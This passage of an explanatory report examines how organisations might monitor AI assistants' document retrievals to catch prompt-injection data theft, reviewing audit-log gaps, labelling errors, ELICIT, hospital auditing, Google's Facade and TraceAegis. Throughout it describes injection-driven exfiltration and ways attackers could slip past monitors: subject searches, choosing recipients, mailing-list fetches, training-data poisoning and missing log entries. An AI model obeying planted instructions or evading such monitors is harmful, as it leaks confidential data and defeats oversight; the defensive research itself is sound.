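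Fingerprints also limit the risk of leaks from the logs themselves. A log of every request and retrieved passage would be a large store of confidential text, and Zhang and colleagues list leaks through logs among the threats to watch for. Storing fingerprints instead makes it possible to confirm that the assistant read a certain passage without keeping a copy of it.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* is a position paper, and Zhang and colleagues do not measure how many attacks their records would reveal. Their list shows what information a monitor could use, but not how well the monitor would use it.

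### When the log misses an access

Even a well-designed record is useless if the software fails to write it. In July 2025 a researcher at the security-training firm Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without recording in the audit log that it had opened it. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* reports that a user could cause this by wording a request a certain way, and that it could also happen by accident. Michael Bargury of Zenity, another security firm, had reported the problem to Microsoft a year earlier. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, Microsoft fixed the flaw on 17 August 2025 and rated it "important", but reportedly chose not to notify customers.

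Pistachio's researcher was worried about dishonest employees. Planted instructions might have had the same effect, although nobody appears to have published a test. A retrieval monitor that reads the audit log could not have caught such a theft, however good its detection method.

The organisation would also have struggled to notice the gap. When Copilot opens a file for a user, the audit log contains a Copilot entry instead of the ordinary file-access entry. Pistachio considers this the right design, but if the Copilot entry is missing, there may be no other entry to reveal the omission. Logs from before the fix may also leave out some of what employees did through Copilot, which is a problem for a monitor that learns normal behaviour from them.

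### When the labels are missing or wrong

Even with a complete log, a monitor that looks for boundary crossings depends on labels, and many sensitive files have none. Microsoft is planning a partial remedy for Cowork. According to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026), the control would keep unlabeled files and emails out of Cowork's answers if Microsoft's software had already classified them as sensitive. This will depend on the earlier classification being right. Microsoft expects to release the control in January 2027.

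Labels also go out of date. A monitor would miss the theft of an acquisition plan that began as a draft marked Internal and was never relabeled. It would also raise a false alarm whenever an assistant answered a customer using a published results announcement that was still marked Confidential.

Permissions cause a similar problem. In Bell and LaPadula's model, someone has decided what each user is cleared to read. A company's permissions are a poor substitute for those clearances because many are accidental. People Matters, a workplace news site, reports that outdated sharing settings, public links and overly broad groups can give employees access to more than their employer intended. It quotes Bargury, whose firm sells security for AI agents, as saying he has seen "many cases" in which agents revealed important information to such employees. He argues that before AI assistants, the effort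 of searching kept most people from finding these files.

If an employee asks Copilot to help with her performance goals and it returns a confidential restructuring plan, a monitor should probably raise an alarm. But nobody has hijacked the session, so the alarm counts as a false positive for a hijacking detector, even though the security team would want to know about the sharing mistake. A firm that fixed its permissions first would get fewer such alarms.

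An AI assistant can still process a confidential item that is correctly labelled and protected. A fault in Copilot Chat caused it to summarise emails marked confidential, although company policies were set to exclude them. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports that the fault affected messages in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders, that it came to light on 21 January 2026 and that Microsoft blamed an error in its code. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that inboxes were unaffected. Knutsson's *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security* notes that Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February and did not disclose how many organisations the fault had affected.

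Microsoft told ITPro that the fault gave nobody access to information they were not already authorised to see. In Bell and LaPadula's terms, there was no reading up. But the fault put confidential text into sessions where the policy was meant to exclude it, and a planted instruction could have reached it there. A monitor that checked the labels independently of Copilot might have detected confidential emails in the log, if the records for those emails were complete. It would also have raised an alarm each time an employee asked for a summary of her own confidential drafts, and few if any of those alarms would have involved an attacker.

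### Can a model write the labels?

A company with millions of unlabelled files might ask a language model to label them. Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Conductor*, tested this with 105 synthetic documents from an imaginary clinic. They labelled each document by hand with a sensitivity tier and a list of roles allowed to read it, such as doctors or billing staff. They paired every document with each of 24 fictional people to make 2,520 requests, and a fixed program used the labels to allow or refuse each one. Then they replaced their labels with ones written by language models, in seven configurations.

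The models chose the right tier for 78% to 86% of the documents, but correctly listed all the roles allowed to read a document, with no extras, for only 23% to 80%. Using the models' labels, the program wrongly allowed between 9 and 64 requests and wrongly refused between 26 and 100. Thornton and colleagues traced every wrong decision to the list of roles.

The tier is the closer match to a company's sensitivity label, so a monitor would rely on the part the models handled better. Most tier errors involved records that mixed clinical and financial material. But a tier doesn't capture need-to-know. In 367 of the 2,520 requests, the person's role allowed them to read that kind of document but they had no authorised connection to its subject, as when a nurse asks about someone else's patient. The label is the same whether or not the nurse is treating the patient, so a monitor would need another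 source, such as the list of patients assigned to her.

The models were also inconsistent. Thornton and colleagues had each configuration label the same documents five times with identical instructions, and between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 decisions changed from one run to another. If a company relabelled its files every night, a retrieval that passed on Monday could set off an alarm on Tuesday. A majority vote of the five runs barely helped one model and made another slightly worse than any of its single runs.

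The test used one small set of invented documents and scored the models against one person's labels, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable differences of opinion. The models' inconsistency does not depend on those labels. Newer models may do better, though the larger models in the test were not reliably better than the smaller ones.

A monitor also has to decide how sensitive the user's task is, because it compares the document with the task. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) had a language model write 600 workplace requests and rate each one as low, medium or high sensitivity, then rated a random 60 himself. He and the model agreed on only 36 of the 60 (60%).

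Noyan reviewed the 24 disagreements and judged his own rating correct in 17 cases and the model's in 6, with one ambiguous. If all 36 shared ratings were right, the model was right on 42 of the 60 requests, or 70%. The true figure could be lower, because both raters could be wrong where they agreed, or higher, because Noyan was judging his own work. The medium rating caused most of the disagreements, and he thought the boundary was unclear in many of the tasks. He left the ratings out of his main results. He and the model agreed much more closely on which tools a task required, matching on 97% of individual decisions. A monitor might therefore work better if it checks whether a mail summary requires a file search than if it rates how sensitive a mail summary is.

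### One wrong label, two kinds of error

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever an assistant retrieves a Confidential document during a routine task. It will miss the theft of an acquisition plan that was labelled too low, and raise false alarms over a canteen menu that was labelled too high. Errors in rating the task have the opposite effect. If a mail summary is rated too high, the monitor will treat the theft of the plan as normal. If a board report is rated too low, the monitor will raise an alarm when the assistant retrieves documents the report legitimately needs.

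Failing to label confidential documents and wrongly labeling ordinary ones have different effects, because most documents are ordinary. Suppose a company has 100,000 documents, of which 5,000 are actually confidential. Its staff failed to label 15% of the confidential documents and wrongly marked 2% of the ordinary ones as Confidential.

| | Marked Confidential | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
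| Truly confidential | 4,250 | 750 | 5,000 |
| Ordinary | 1,900 | 93,100 | 95,000 |
| Total | 6,150 | 93,850 | 100,000 |

If thieves took confidential documents at random, the monitor could catch at most 85% of the thefts, even with a perfect log. Of the 6,150 documents marked Confidential, 1,900 (31%) would be ordinary documents that cause false alarms. If 1% of ordinary documents were mismarked instead of 2%, that share would fall to 18%.

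The 85% could be too high or too low, depending on how the thief searches. A thief who tells the assistant to look for files marked Confidential will mostly take documents that the monitor is watching, but a request for anything about an acquisition will return the unmarked plan as readily as the marked one. A thief who knows how the monitor works therefore has a reason to search by subject. A record of which documents each employee normally opens could help with the unmarked files, because it does not depend on labels.

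## How well does document-access monitoring catch human insiders?

Security teams were searching access records for dishonest staff long before AI assistants existed. An employee who steals documents presents much the same problem as a hijacked assistant, because both have permission to open the documents. Tests on real logs are rare, but researchers have published results from a corporate network, a hospital system and Google. None of these tests involved an AI assistant, so any conclusions about hijacked sessions are inferences.

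### ELICIT: 76 detectors on an office network

Maloof and Stephens (2007) open *elicit* with the case of an intelligence analyst. The FBI arrested him after he allegedly searched for material on the Philippines, which had nothing to do with his assignments, and printed or downloaded 101 classified documents. ELICIT is a research prototype from MITRE for finding people like him, who have permission to open a document but no need to know its contents.

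The researchers recorded 284 days of traffic on a large corporate network and converted it into more than 91 million events, such as file reads, searches and print jobs. They also collected each person's job title, department, projects and office floor, and used email traffic to work out who was in contact with whom.

They then wrote 76 detectors, each for one kind of suspicious behaviour. One raised an alert when a search contained any of thirteen sensitive words, such as "proprietary". Another raised an alert when someone opened far more documents in 15 minutes than they usually did. The detector closest to a retrieval monitor raised an alert when a person took files from too many folders belonging to people outside their social network. A statistical model called a Bayesian network combined the alerts into a daily threat score between 0 and 1 for each person, and ELICIT flagged anyone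 who scored above 0.5.

To test ELICIT, colleagues played thieves on the live network, following scenarios based on real spy cases. Its developers did not know the scenarios in advance. ELICIT flagged the insiders on 16 of the 19 days they were active, a detection rate of 84%. It also flagged an average of 23 innocent people a day out of 1,548, a false-positive rate of 1.5%.

The ranking was better than you would expect from those figures. The insider had the highest score of anyone on the network on 12 of the 19 days, and the second highest on three more. An analyst who investigated only the top two people each day would have caught the insider on 15 of the 19 days.

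The 19 days are not independent tests, however, because three people acted out all the thefts and one of them accounts for 11 of the days. ELICIT flagged the insider at some point in five of the six thefts, and on the first day in four. The researchers excluded two more thefts because a wrong setting had sent the traffic around their sensors, and, as with Copilot's missing log entries, no detection method could have made up for the missing data.

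ELICIT missed three days because it had no detectors for the systems involved. The insider took software from an internal repository on two of those days, but the detectors focused on documents. On the third, an insider browsed a financial system and set off only two detectors. When the same person returned and engaged in more activity of more kinds, about twenty detectors raised alerts each day and the insider rose to the top of the ranking.

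A hijacked assistant that sweeps up files might leave a similar trail. One that fetches a single document would look more like the insider on a quiet first day, and the theft may end there, with no later activity to detect. Some of ELICIT's detectors also watched printing, which was often the only way to take information out of the organisations MITRE had in mind. The 84% figure therefore reflects both retrieval monitoring and outbound monitoring.

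Administrative staff made up 10% of the users but caused 39% of the false alarms, nearly six times the rate per person of other staff. They open many documents and work across departments, both of which the detectors flag as signs of theft. An AI assistant that searches the whole organisation on someone's behalf probably has a similar access pattern.

### Hospital auditing: a reason for every access

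ELICIT looks for unusual behaviour, whereas Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, look for a legitimate reason behind each access, so that the auditor has to review only the accesses without one. They developed the method for hospitals, which let staff open far more patient records than they need because denying access at the wrong moment could harm a patient.

In their system, a reason is a chain of database entries that leads from the patient to the employee who opened the record. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, the appointment explains why Dave opened her record. If Nurse Nick works with Dave, it also explains Nick's access. An appointment with another doctor does not explain Dave's access, because the chain does not reach him.

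Fabbri and LeFevre tested this on a week of logs from the University of Michigan Health System, which recorded about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 employees to the records of 124,000 patients. Their best set of explanations covered more than 94% of the accesses on the final day. That leaves up to 6% unexplained, or nearly 39,000 accesses on an average day.

Most of the explained accesses were repeats, in which an employee reopened a record. An earlier access is a poor reason to treat a later one as legitimate, since it would also explain a snoop's second look at a neighbour's record. First-time accesses are harder to explain, and appointments, visits and documents written by the employee explained only 11% of them.

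Much of the gap came from missing data. Hospitals book appointments with doctors but not with the nurses who work beside them. Fabbri and LeFevre made up for this by grouping employees who tended to open the same patients' records. These groups were more useful than official departments, partly because the hospital gave nurses and doctors different department codes even when they worked together. With the groups and added records of laboratory tests, medication and radiology, the system explained 73% of first accesses.

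The extra explanations were also looser. The researchers measured this by mixing in an equal number of fake accesses, made by pairing employees and patients at random. In one version with the extra records, only 66% of the explained accesses were real, so the system explained about one random access for every two real ones. Real snooping would be harder to exclude than random accesses, because snoops tend to look up colleagues, relatives and celebrities whose records may well connect to the snoop's own department.

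The 94% that later work often repeats is the share of accesses an auditor could set aside, not a detection rate. Fabbri and LeFevre had no known cases of improper access to look for, so they could not measure how many were among the remaining accesses. They later added diagnoses as a further source of reasons for access, in *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* (2012). According to a slide about the company that grew out of this research, in Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017), its product filters out 95% to 99% of accesses, but the slide doesn't include how many improper ones it catches. Some hospitals use fixed rules, such as flagging anyone who opens a co-worker's record, but *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (Hedda, Malin and colleagues, 2018) found that researchers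 had hardly studied whether such rules work.

An office could use the same idea, since a shared project, a calendar meeting or an earlier email might explain why an assistant fetched a document. But prompt injection adds a difficulty that hospitals do not have, because the attacker can create the explanation. A stranger cannot book Alice an appointment with Dr Dave, but anyone can send an employee an email that mentions the acquisition. If the monitor accepts that email as a reason to open the acquisition plan, it will treat the attack as normal access.

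### Facade: who normally reads this document?

Since 2018, Google has used a system called Facade to look for employees who misuse their access and accounts taken over by outsiders. Facade scores individual accesses to documents, database tables and internal websites (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, *Facade*, 2026), which makes it the published system most similar to a retrieval monitor.

Facade represents a document by the people who have opened it before, each weighted by how often, and ignores its contents. If Priya accounts for six of the ten previous accesses, Tom for three and Lena for one, Facade represents the document as Priya 0.6, Tom 0.3, Lena 0.1. This doesn't require labels, because even an unlabelled acquisition plan has a history of readers from the finance department. Facade needs some access history, so it skips the first access to any resource. It also skips resources that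 more than 2,000 people open in a day.

Facade describes each employee by job type, length of service and a weighted list of colleagues. It draws the colleagues from shared meetings, code reviews, the management structure and the cost centre (the employee's budget unit). The description leaves out the employee's name. Someone who changes teams gets a new list of colleagues, and the model can score them without retraining.

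One neural network converts the document's list of readers into a vector, a long list of numbers. Another converts the employee's description into a vector of the same length. Facade then measures the angle between the two vectors. A small angle means this kind of employee usually opens this kind of document, and a large angle means the access is unusual.

Training the networks requires examples of bad accesses, and Google has very few. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore create artificial ones from a year of real access logs. They assume that nearly all the logged accesses are harmless, and pair each document with the description of someone who did not make that access. If Alice opened a budget and Bob opened a circuit diagram, the training data gains two false pairs, Alice with the diagram and Bob with the budget. The networks train on ten such mismatches for every real access and learn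 to tell the two apart.

Some mismatched pairs are plausible, such as when Alice and Bob are on the same team and could each have opened either document. With enough data this does not matter, because such pairs also appear among the real accesses.

### The ratio that the model learns

Let P(document, user) be the share of logged accesses in which this kind of user opens this document. P(document) is the document's share of all accesses, and P(user) is the share made by this kind of user. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that an ideally trained model ranks accesses by a ratio that statisticians call lift:

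$$L = \frac{P(\text{document}, \text{user})}{P(\text{document}) \times P(\text{user})}$$

The denominator is how often the pair would occur if people's jobs had no effect on which documents they opened. A ratio of 1 means the pair occurs that often. The lower the ratio, the more suspicious the access.

The ratio follows from the way the training data is made up. A given pair appears among the real accesses with frequency P(document, user). Among the mismatches it appears with frequency P(document) × P(user), because shuffling breaks any connection between the two. With ten mismatches for every real access, the chance that a given pair is real is

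$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{document}, \text{user}) = \frac{L}{L + 10}$$

This chance rises with *L*, so the best possible model for spotting mismatches must rank the pairs by *L*. The paper's more general proof covers a range of ways to penalise the model's errors during training.

Suppose a company's log contains one million accesses. The finance team made 2% of them, and the engineers who work on maps made 5%. The acquisition plan was accessed 400 times, and an obscure design note about maps was accessed twice.

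| Document | Team | Accesses expected by chance | Actual accesses | Ratio *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition plan | Finance | 8 | 320 | 40 |
| Acquisition plan | Maps engineers | 20 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Maps design note | Maps engineers | 0.1 | 2 | 20 |

The engineer who opened the acquisition plan stands out. Accesses to the design note are almost as rare, at two in a million, but the ratio is high because hardly anyone except a maps engineer would want it. A monitor based on rarity alone would have flagged both.

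The same table shows what happens when an attacker hijacks an assistant to fetch the acquisition plan. If the assistant belongs to a maps engineer, the fetch gets a ratio of 0.05 and ranks high on the analysts' list, but if it belongs to a finance analyst, the ratio is 40 and the theft looks like ordinary work. The formula does not include what the finance analyst asked her assistant to do.

### Fifteen volunteers at Google

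Google recruited 15 employees to spend two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. Most were software engineers, and all had an interest in security. They worked in groups, each of which chose one of four targets: an unreleased hardware product, AI research, security research or the workings of a media-sharing platform. They had no list of files to find, and company policy barred them from taking any data out. Investigators then matched the volunteers' reports to the logs and found 980 events from the simulated attacks, including 258 document accesses. The background data was the ordinary activity of more than 100,000 employees, which came to about 10 billion events a year after Google removed repeated events.

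Kantchelian and colleagues ranked all events by score and asked how far down the list an analyst would have to read to find the attacks. Because attacks are rare, the share of events the analyst reads is almost the same as the false-positive rate.

| Share of events read | Events a day, at 10 billion a year | Attack events found |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 1,000,000 | About 80 | The first one |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 270 | 4, all aimed at the hardware product |
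| 1 in 10,000 | About 2,700 | Almost 10% of those aimed at the hardware product, and at least one for three of the four targets |

The paper's most striking figure, a false-positive rate as low as 0.0003%, comes from the top row. This is Facade's false-positive rate when the first of 980 attack events appears. At that setting, the analyst would miss nearly all the others.

Missing most events is less serious when the insider is human, because each volunteer left dozens of traces and one good alert would lead an investigator to the rest. Many of the low-scoring events were also harmless in themselves, such as looking up an employee in the company directory. A hijacked assistant gives the analyst far fewer chances, because the whole theft may consist of one retrieval. If that retrieval gets a low score, the log may contain no other evidence.

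Facade was better at scoring documents and database tables than requests to internal websites, which made up 686 of the 980 events, so a monitor that covered only documents might do better than Facade did overall. Kantchelian and colleagues found document attacks by reading one event in 100,000, without the extra filtering that website requests needed.

### Ranking people instead of events

Reading thousands of separate events a day was too much work even for Google, and analysts tire of jumping between unrelated cases. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore tested a second method, which ranks people by everything they did in the past seven days.

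Facade sorts each person's accesses into clusters of similar ones, takes the highest suspicion score in each cluster and adds those scores together. Adding up all of a person's scores would put the busiest people at the top. With clustering, opening fifty pages of one odd website counts about as much as opening one page, while opening an odd website, an odd spreadsheet and an odd database counts about three times as much. Simpler methods, such as taking each person's highest or average score, needed far more audits to find as many attackers.

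With ten people audited each day, at most 0.01% of the workforce, this method found 3 to 4 of the 15 attackers, or 20% to 27%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from 4% to 48% for 3 out of 15 and from 8% to 55% for 4 out of 15. These intervals assume that the attackers worked independently, although Google encouraged them to collaborate.

ELICIT's much higher figure of 84% came from a network with only 1,548 active users a day. Ranking first among 1,548 people is roughly equivalent to ranking in the top 65 among 100,000, and an analyst limited to ten audits a day could not check all 65. ELICIT's threshold was also much looser. If Google flagged 1.5% of its staff, analysts would have at least 1,500 people to investigate every day.

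Neither test accounts for the analyst's mistakes. Kantchelian and colleagues assume that an analyst who looks at an attacker will recognise him, which would be optimistic for a hijacked assistant. An auditor can ask an employee why he opened a file, but if the employee's assistant opened it, he may not know that it did.

Ranking by person also works better against slow theft than fast theft. A volunteer who spent two weeks exploring the company produced several kinds of odd access, which Facade could add up. A hijacked session might add only one odd document to a week of normal work, so the employee's total would barely change. In Google's test, analysts also waited a week after auditing someone before reviewing that person again. This saved time, but an attacker could exploit a recently cleared employee's access during that week without review.

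### Why other published rates look better

Researchers who lack a real company's logs usually test on synthetic ones, often the CERT Insider Threat Test Dataset, which simulates office activity with planted attacks. Its makers generated the harmless behaviour by random sampling from assumed probabilities. Kantchelian and colleagues object that real employees are far more varied and unpredictable than that. Attacks are easy to spot among the more uniform simulated behaviour, so a detector tested on the dataset may produce many more false alarms in a real company. Even on this easier data, published systems often report false-positive rates around 1%, which at Google would produce more alerts than analysts could handle.

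Google's criticism is sound, and others make it too. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* notes that studies of hospital monitoring rarely use real audit logs. But the criticism is also partly self-serving, since it leaves nothing to compare Facade against. Outsiders cannot repeat Google's test either, because Google has published the code but not the trained model or the logs.

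Invented data can also contain far too many attacks. In *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange*, Hoang (2026) simulated 500 sessions of access to health records and made 99 of them anomalous. Simple rules caught all 99 with a precision of about 85%, which implies about 17 false alarms among the 401 harmless sessions, a false-positive rate of roughly 4%. If one session in 10,000 were an attack instead of one in five, the same rules would still catch every attack, but their precision would fall to about 0.2%.

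### What Facade would miss

Kantchelian and colleagues say Facade's main limitation is that it cannot detect malicious actions that look like an employee's everyday work. An engineer who steals the designs he works on every day will get a low score, and Google relies on other defences to stop him. The test included no such cases because the volunteers were told to look outside their normal work, so its detection rates apply only to theft that differs from an employee's everyday work.

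This gap is probably wider for prompt injection. A dishonest employee has to behave oddly to get something from another department, but an outsider can choose whom to email. An attacker who wants the acquisition plan will do better to email the finance director than a maps engineer, and then every file he wants has a high ratio. An attacker who knows little about the company may choose badly, and a message sent to every address he can find will mostly reach the wrong people. Nobody appears to have measured how well attackers choose.

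Facade also removes accesses from the analysts' list when several people with similar colleagues open similar resources at about the same time, on the assumption that they share a business reason. Kantchelian and colleagues consider this filter safe because compromising several employees is much harder than compromising one, but with prompt injection it may be no harder. One message to a mailing list could make a whole team's assistants fetch the same file in the same hour, and the filter would hide the theft from analysts. The filter made no noticeable difference for documents in Google's test, so a document monitor could do without it.

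Attackers can also try to teach the system that their behaviour is normal. Kantchelian and colleagues simulated this by copying the attack events into the training data as if they were harmless. With up to 16 copies, Facade still found some of the attacks at 1 audit in 10,000, but with 256 copies it did worse than chance. A single theft would not poison the model, but a malicious skill that runs with every weekly recap, as in PromptArmor's attack, might eventually do so. Each run would also add the employee to the document's list of regular readers.

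Ordinary use of an assistant may make the same records less reliable, because its irrelevant retrievals are logged as the employee's. In another of Google's experiments, performance fell noticeably once random mismatches made up 1% or more of the supposedly normal accesses. An assistant's irrelevant retrievals are not random, so the effect could be smaller. A company could avoid the problem by excluding these retrievals from the histories it uses for training.

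Document-access monitoring can also take a long time to set up. Google took several years to make all the necessary logs available, according to an earlier version of *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024). Few organisations have Google's engineering resources, although a firm that monitored only one assistant would need far fewer logs.

Facade's description of an employee is also designed for a person who attends meetings and has a manager. If an AI assistant acts under an employee's name, Facade could use that employee's description for it, but would have the same blind spot for the employee's everyday work. An agent with its own account has no colleagues to list in a description. Kantchelian et al. believe that training on mismatched pairs could also work for AI agents, but they don't specify what should replace the list of colleagues.

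## How could a monitor tell a hijacked agent's retrievals from its normal work?

A monitor needs a baseline to compare retrievals with before it can flag one as unusual. The baseline could be the documents the employee normally opens, the documents the agent normally retrieves, or the request the employee has just made. Each misses different thefts, and a sophisticated detection method cannot make up for a badly chosen baseline.

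### The user's history, the agent's history or the present request

Facade compares a document's usual readers with the job and colleagues of the employee who opens it. This misses the theft of documents she works with every day. It can also raise false alarms when she takes on something new, which an AI assistant makes easier. For example, an engineer who has never opened a supplier contract can ask the assistant to summarize ten of them.

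Comparing an agent's retrievals with its own history works well if the agent does only one job. An agent that directs patients to hospital departments makes the same few tool calls in much the same order, so a search for the payroll file would stand out. A general office assistant has no such routine. Suppose the 10,000 employees of the invented firm share one assistant, and 50 people in finance each have it open the acquisition plan once a working day. After 20 working days, the plan appears in the assistant's history 1,000 times. If an attacker then hijacks the assistant while it is working for a maps engineer and has it retrieve the plan, that 1,001st retrieval would not stand out.

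Splitting that history by employee brings back the weaknesses of the user baseline. Splitting it by kind of task is more promising, because very few travel summaries require retrieving an acquisition plan. But many tasks will have little or no history when thousands of people make new kinds of requests every day.

A monitor that compares retrievals with the current request needs no history, so it can handle new employees and new tasks. The request also gives it some evidence of why the assistant fetched a document, which the permission system lacks. However, a broad request such as a weekly recap can justify almost any document, and in an attack like SearchLeak the attacker writes the request. The monitor also needs the text of the request, which is not in Copilot's standard audit record.

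### Counting what the agent retrieves

The simplest method uses only the list of retrieved items. The monitor counts the documents, folders and sensitivity labels in a session, compares the totals with similar sessions, and raises an alarm if they exceed some limit. Zhang and colleagues propose two such measures. One looks for "retrieval shotgunning", in which someone sends unusually broad queries, or queries slanted towards sensitive topics, to retrieve as many documents as possible. The other is fan-out, the number of tool calls a single prompt triggers. They suggest using it to detect attempts to overload a system, but a sweep of someone's files would also increase it.

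Counting does little against a targeted fetch. If a session normally retrieves eight documents, a ninth is not suspicious.

A monitor can also look across sessions. Zhang and colleagues suggest watching for a document that dominates the search results of otherwise unrelated sessions. The EchoLeak email might have shown this pattern, because it was written to match many everyday questions. This measure could even reveal a no-fetch leak, since it looks for the text carrying the instructions rather than the stolen document. But the staff handbook also answers many questions, so the monitor would have to concentrate on outside text. It would also need several sessions to detect the pattern, by which time the thief may already have the data. Zhang and colleagues propose these measures without testing them.

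### A travel summary with one retrieval too many

Suppose an employee asks, "Summarise my travel plans for Madrid next week." The assistant retrieves five items. The fourth is an email that seems to come from her hotel but contains planted instructions to find the terms of a merger.

One way to catch the theft is to check whether each document matches the request in meaning. The inputs are the text of the request and the text of the document. A sentence encoder, which is a small language model, converts each text into a vector, and the monitor measures the angle between the two:

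$$\text{match} = \frac{r \cdot d}{\lVert r \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

Here *r* is the vector for the request and *d* is the vector for the document. Each retrieval gets one score. A score near 1 means the two texts are close in meaning, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated. This monitor treats any score below 0.30 as a poor match. The scores are invented.

| Step | Retrieved item | From outside? | Match with the request |
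|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calendar entry for the trip | No | 0.71 |
| 2 | Flight booking in the company's travel system | No | 0.68 |
| 3 | Agenda for the Madrid meeting | No | 0.55 |
| 4 | Email from the hotel | Yes | 0.64 |
| 5 | Merger terms | No | 0.12 |

Only the merger file falls below the limit. The monitor has to compare files with the employee's own words, because the merger file would match the assistant's search terms.

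Poor matches also occur in harmless sessions. A scanned receipt with hardly any text might score badly even though the agent needs it for the summary. The order of the steps provides a second clue. The monitor needs the sequence of retrievals and the source of each one so that it can look for a change in what the agent retrieves after outside text enters the session. The first four items average about 0.65, and the score drops to 0.12 immediately after the hotel's email.

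To see how much the order might help, suppose 90% of hijacked sessions and 5% of harmless ones contain a poor match. Among the sessions with a poor match, suppose it follows outside text in all of the hijacked ones but only 30% of the harmless ones.

$$\frac{0.90}{0.05} = 18 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.90}{0.05 \times 0.30} = 60$$

A poor match alone is 18 times as common in hijacked sessions as in harmless ones, and a poor match after outside text is 60 times as common. Checking whether the poor match came after outside text would therefore cut false alarms by 70% without missing any more attacks. The benefit would be much smaller for sales staff, because nearly all their sessions contain outside email.

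### The same five retrievals, with a different request

Now suppose the employee asks, "Summarise my travel plans for Madrid and the merger terms I'll be discussing there." The assistant retrieves the same five items in the same order, and the hotel's email is genuine. The merger file now scores perhaps 0.60, so the monitor lets it through. A monitor that checked only the order of steps would raise a false alarm, because a confidential file still follows an outside email.

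People often don't say exactly what they want. If she writes "Get me ready for Madrid", the merger file might score only 0.15, even though she needs it. The monitor could check the other documents for a reason to retrieve the file, much as the hospital auditing system did, and find that the agenda lists the merger talks. It should accept reasons only from internal documents, since an attacker can mention the merger in an email.

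But if the agenda justifies retrieving the merger file in a harmless session, it also justifies retrieving it in a hijacked one. The request and the list of retrieved items would look the same whether the assistant fetched the file because of the agenda or the email.

One way around this is to run the agent again. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) describes a defence called MELON that compares the agent's next action with and without the user's task. If the assistant still fetches the merger file when given the hotel's email but not the user's request, the email is probably responsible, because a genuine hotel email would give it little reason to look for the file. Rerunning the agent gives better evidence of the cause than a log can, but it requires extra model runs and control of the live agent, so a company that only receives its supplier's audit records cannot do it.

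### TraceAegis: rules learned from normal runs

Request matching treats every session as new, whereas *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns rules from an agent's past runs and uses them as a baseline. Its input is the log of tool calls, which records what the agent sent to each tool, what came back, and the order of the calls. It does not need the agent's prompts or private reasoning, which a customer often cannot get.

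Their first example is an agent that sends patients to the right clinic. It looks up symptom keywords, asks another tool to recommend departments, and then fetches a checklist from each department. TraceAegis learns the rules for such an agent in three steps:

1. It arranges the tools in levels, according to which calls normally lead to which others. The keyword tool is at the top, the recommendation tool is below it, and the departments share the bottom level because the agent can visit them in any order.
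2. It splits each run into short units. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety produces one path to orthopaedics and another to psychiatry.
3. A language model writes a rule for each unit and merges similar ones. "Knee pain leads to orthopaedics" and "arm pain leads to orthopaedics" become a single rule with two possible conditions.

TraceAegis then classifies each new run as normal or abnormal in two stages. It first checks whether the order of calls has appeared before. If it has, a language model checks whether the conditions for that path hold. For example, a run that sends someone with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic passes the first check but fails the second.

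Liu and colleagues tested this on TraceAegis-Bench, which covers the clinic agent and one that files purchase requests for a car maker. For each agent, they generated 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs used an unfamiliar sequence of calls, often because of a malicious tool response or a user request outside the agent's job. The other half used a familiar sequence with a wrong connection, such as treating a service as equipment.

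The researchers report precision and accuracy but not the number of false alarms. Their figures fit a test with 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. The false alarm counts below assume that split and cover the best and worst of the five language models they tried.

| Agent | Language model | Abnormal runs caught, of 300 | Implied false alarms, of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | DeepSeek-V3 | 289 (96%) | 10 (3%) |
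| Clinic | Gemma-3-27B | 280 (93%) | 108 (36%) |
| Purchasing | GPT-OSS-120B | 280 (93%) | 18 (6%) |
| Purchasing | Gemma-3-27B | 214 (71%) | 65 (22%) |

The levels contributed a lot to these results. Without them, the accuracy of the GPT-OSS version on the clinic agent fell from 95% to 42%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

For the purchasing agent, TraceAegis caught every run with an unfamiliar order of calls, whichever language model it used. It missed only runs with a familiar order and a wrong connection. The merger theft would belong in this group, because opening a merger file and opening a flight booking involve the same calls to a search tool and a file reader. Only TraceAegis's second check could catch it. That check also ignores extra conditions as long as at least one item in each position matches the rule. This prevents some false alarms but lets an attacker add things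 unnoticed.

Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis during a security exercise at a technology company, on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 attacks that altered the agent's path, or 94%. The attacks used two basic techniques. One made the agent write its report before running its checks, and the other replaced an ordinary web link with a script. The researchers do not report how many normal runs TraceAegis flagged.

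These results apply to tool calls in general and don't measure the detection of document theft. Some of the abnormal tasks asked the clinic agent to search for sensitive files, but Liu and colleagues did not score those separately. Both benchmark agents also follow a fixed workflow, while a general assistant would produce far more kinds of runs. TraceAegis is designed to keep every relationship it learns, so the more varied the assistant's work, the more sequences would count as normal, including any learned from a hijacked session nobody noticed.

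### AgentDrift: 12,536 labelled runs

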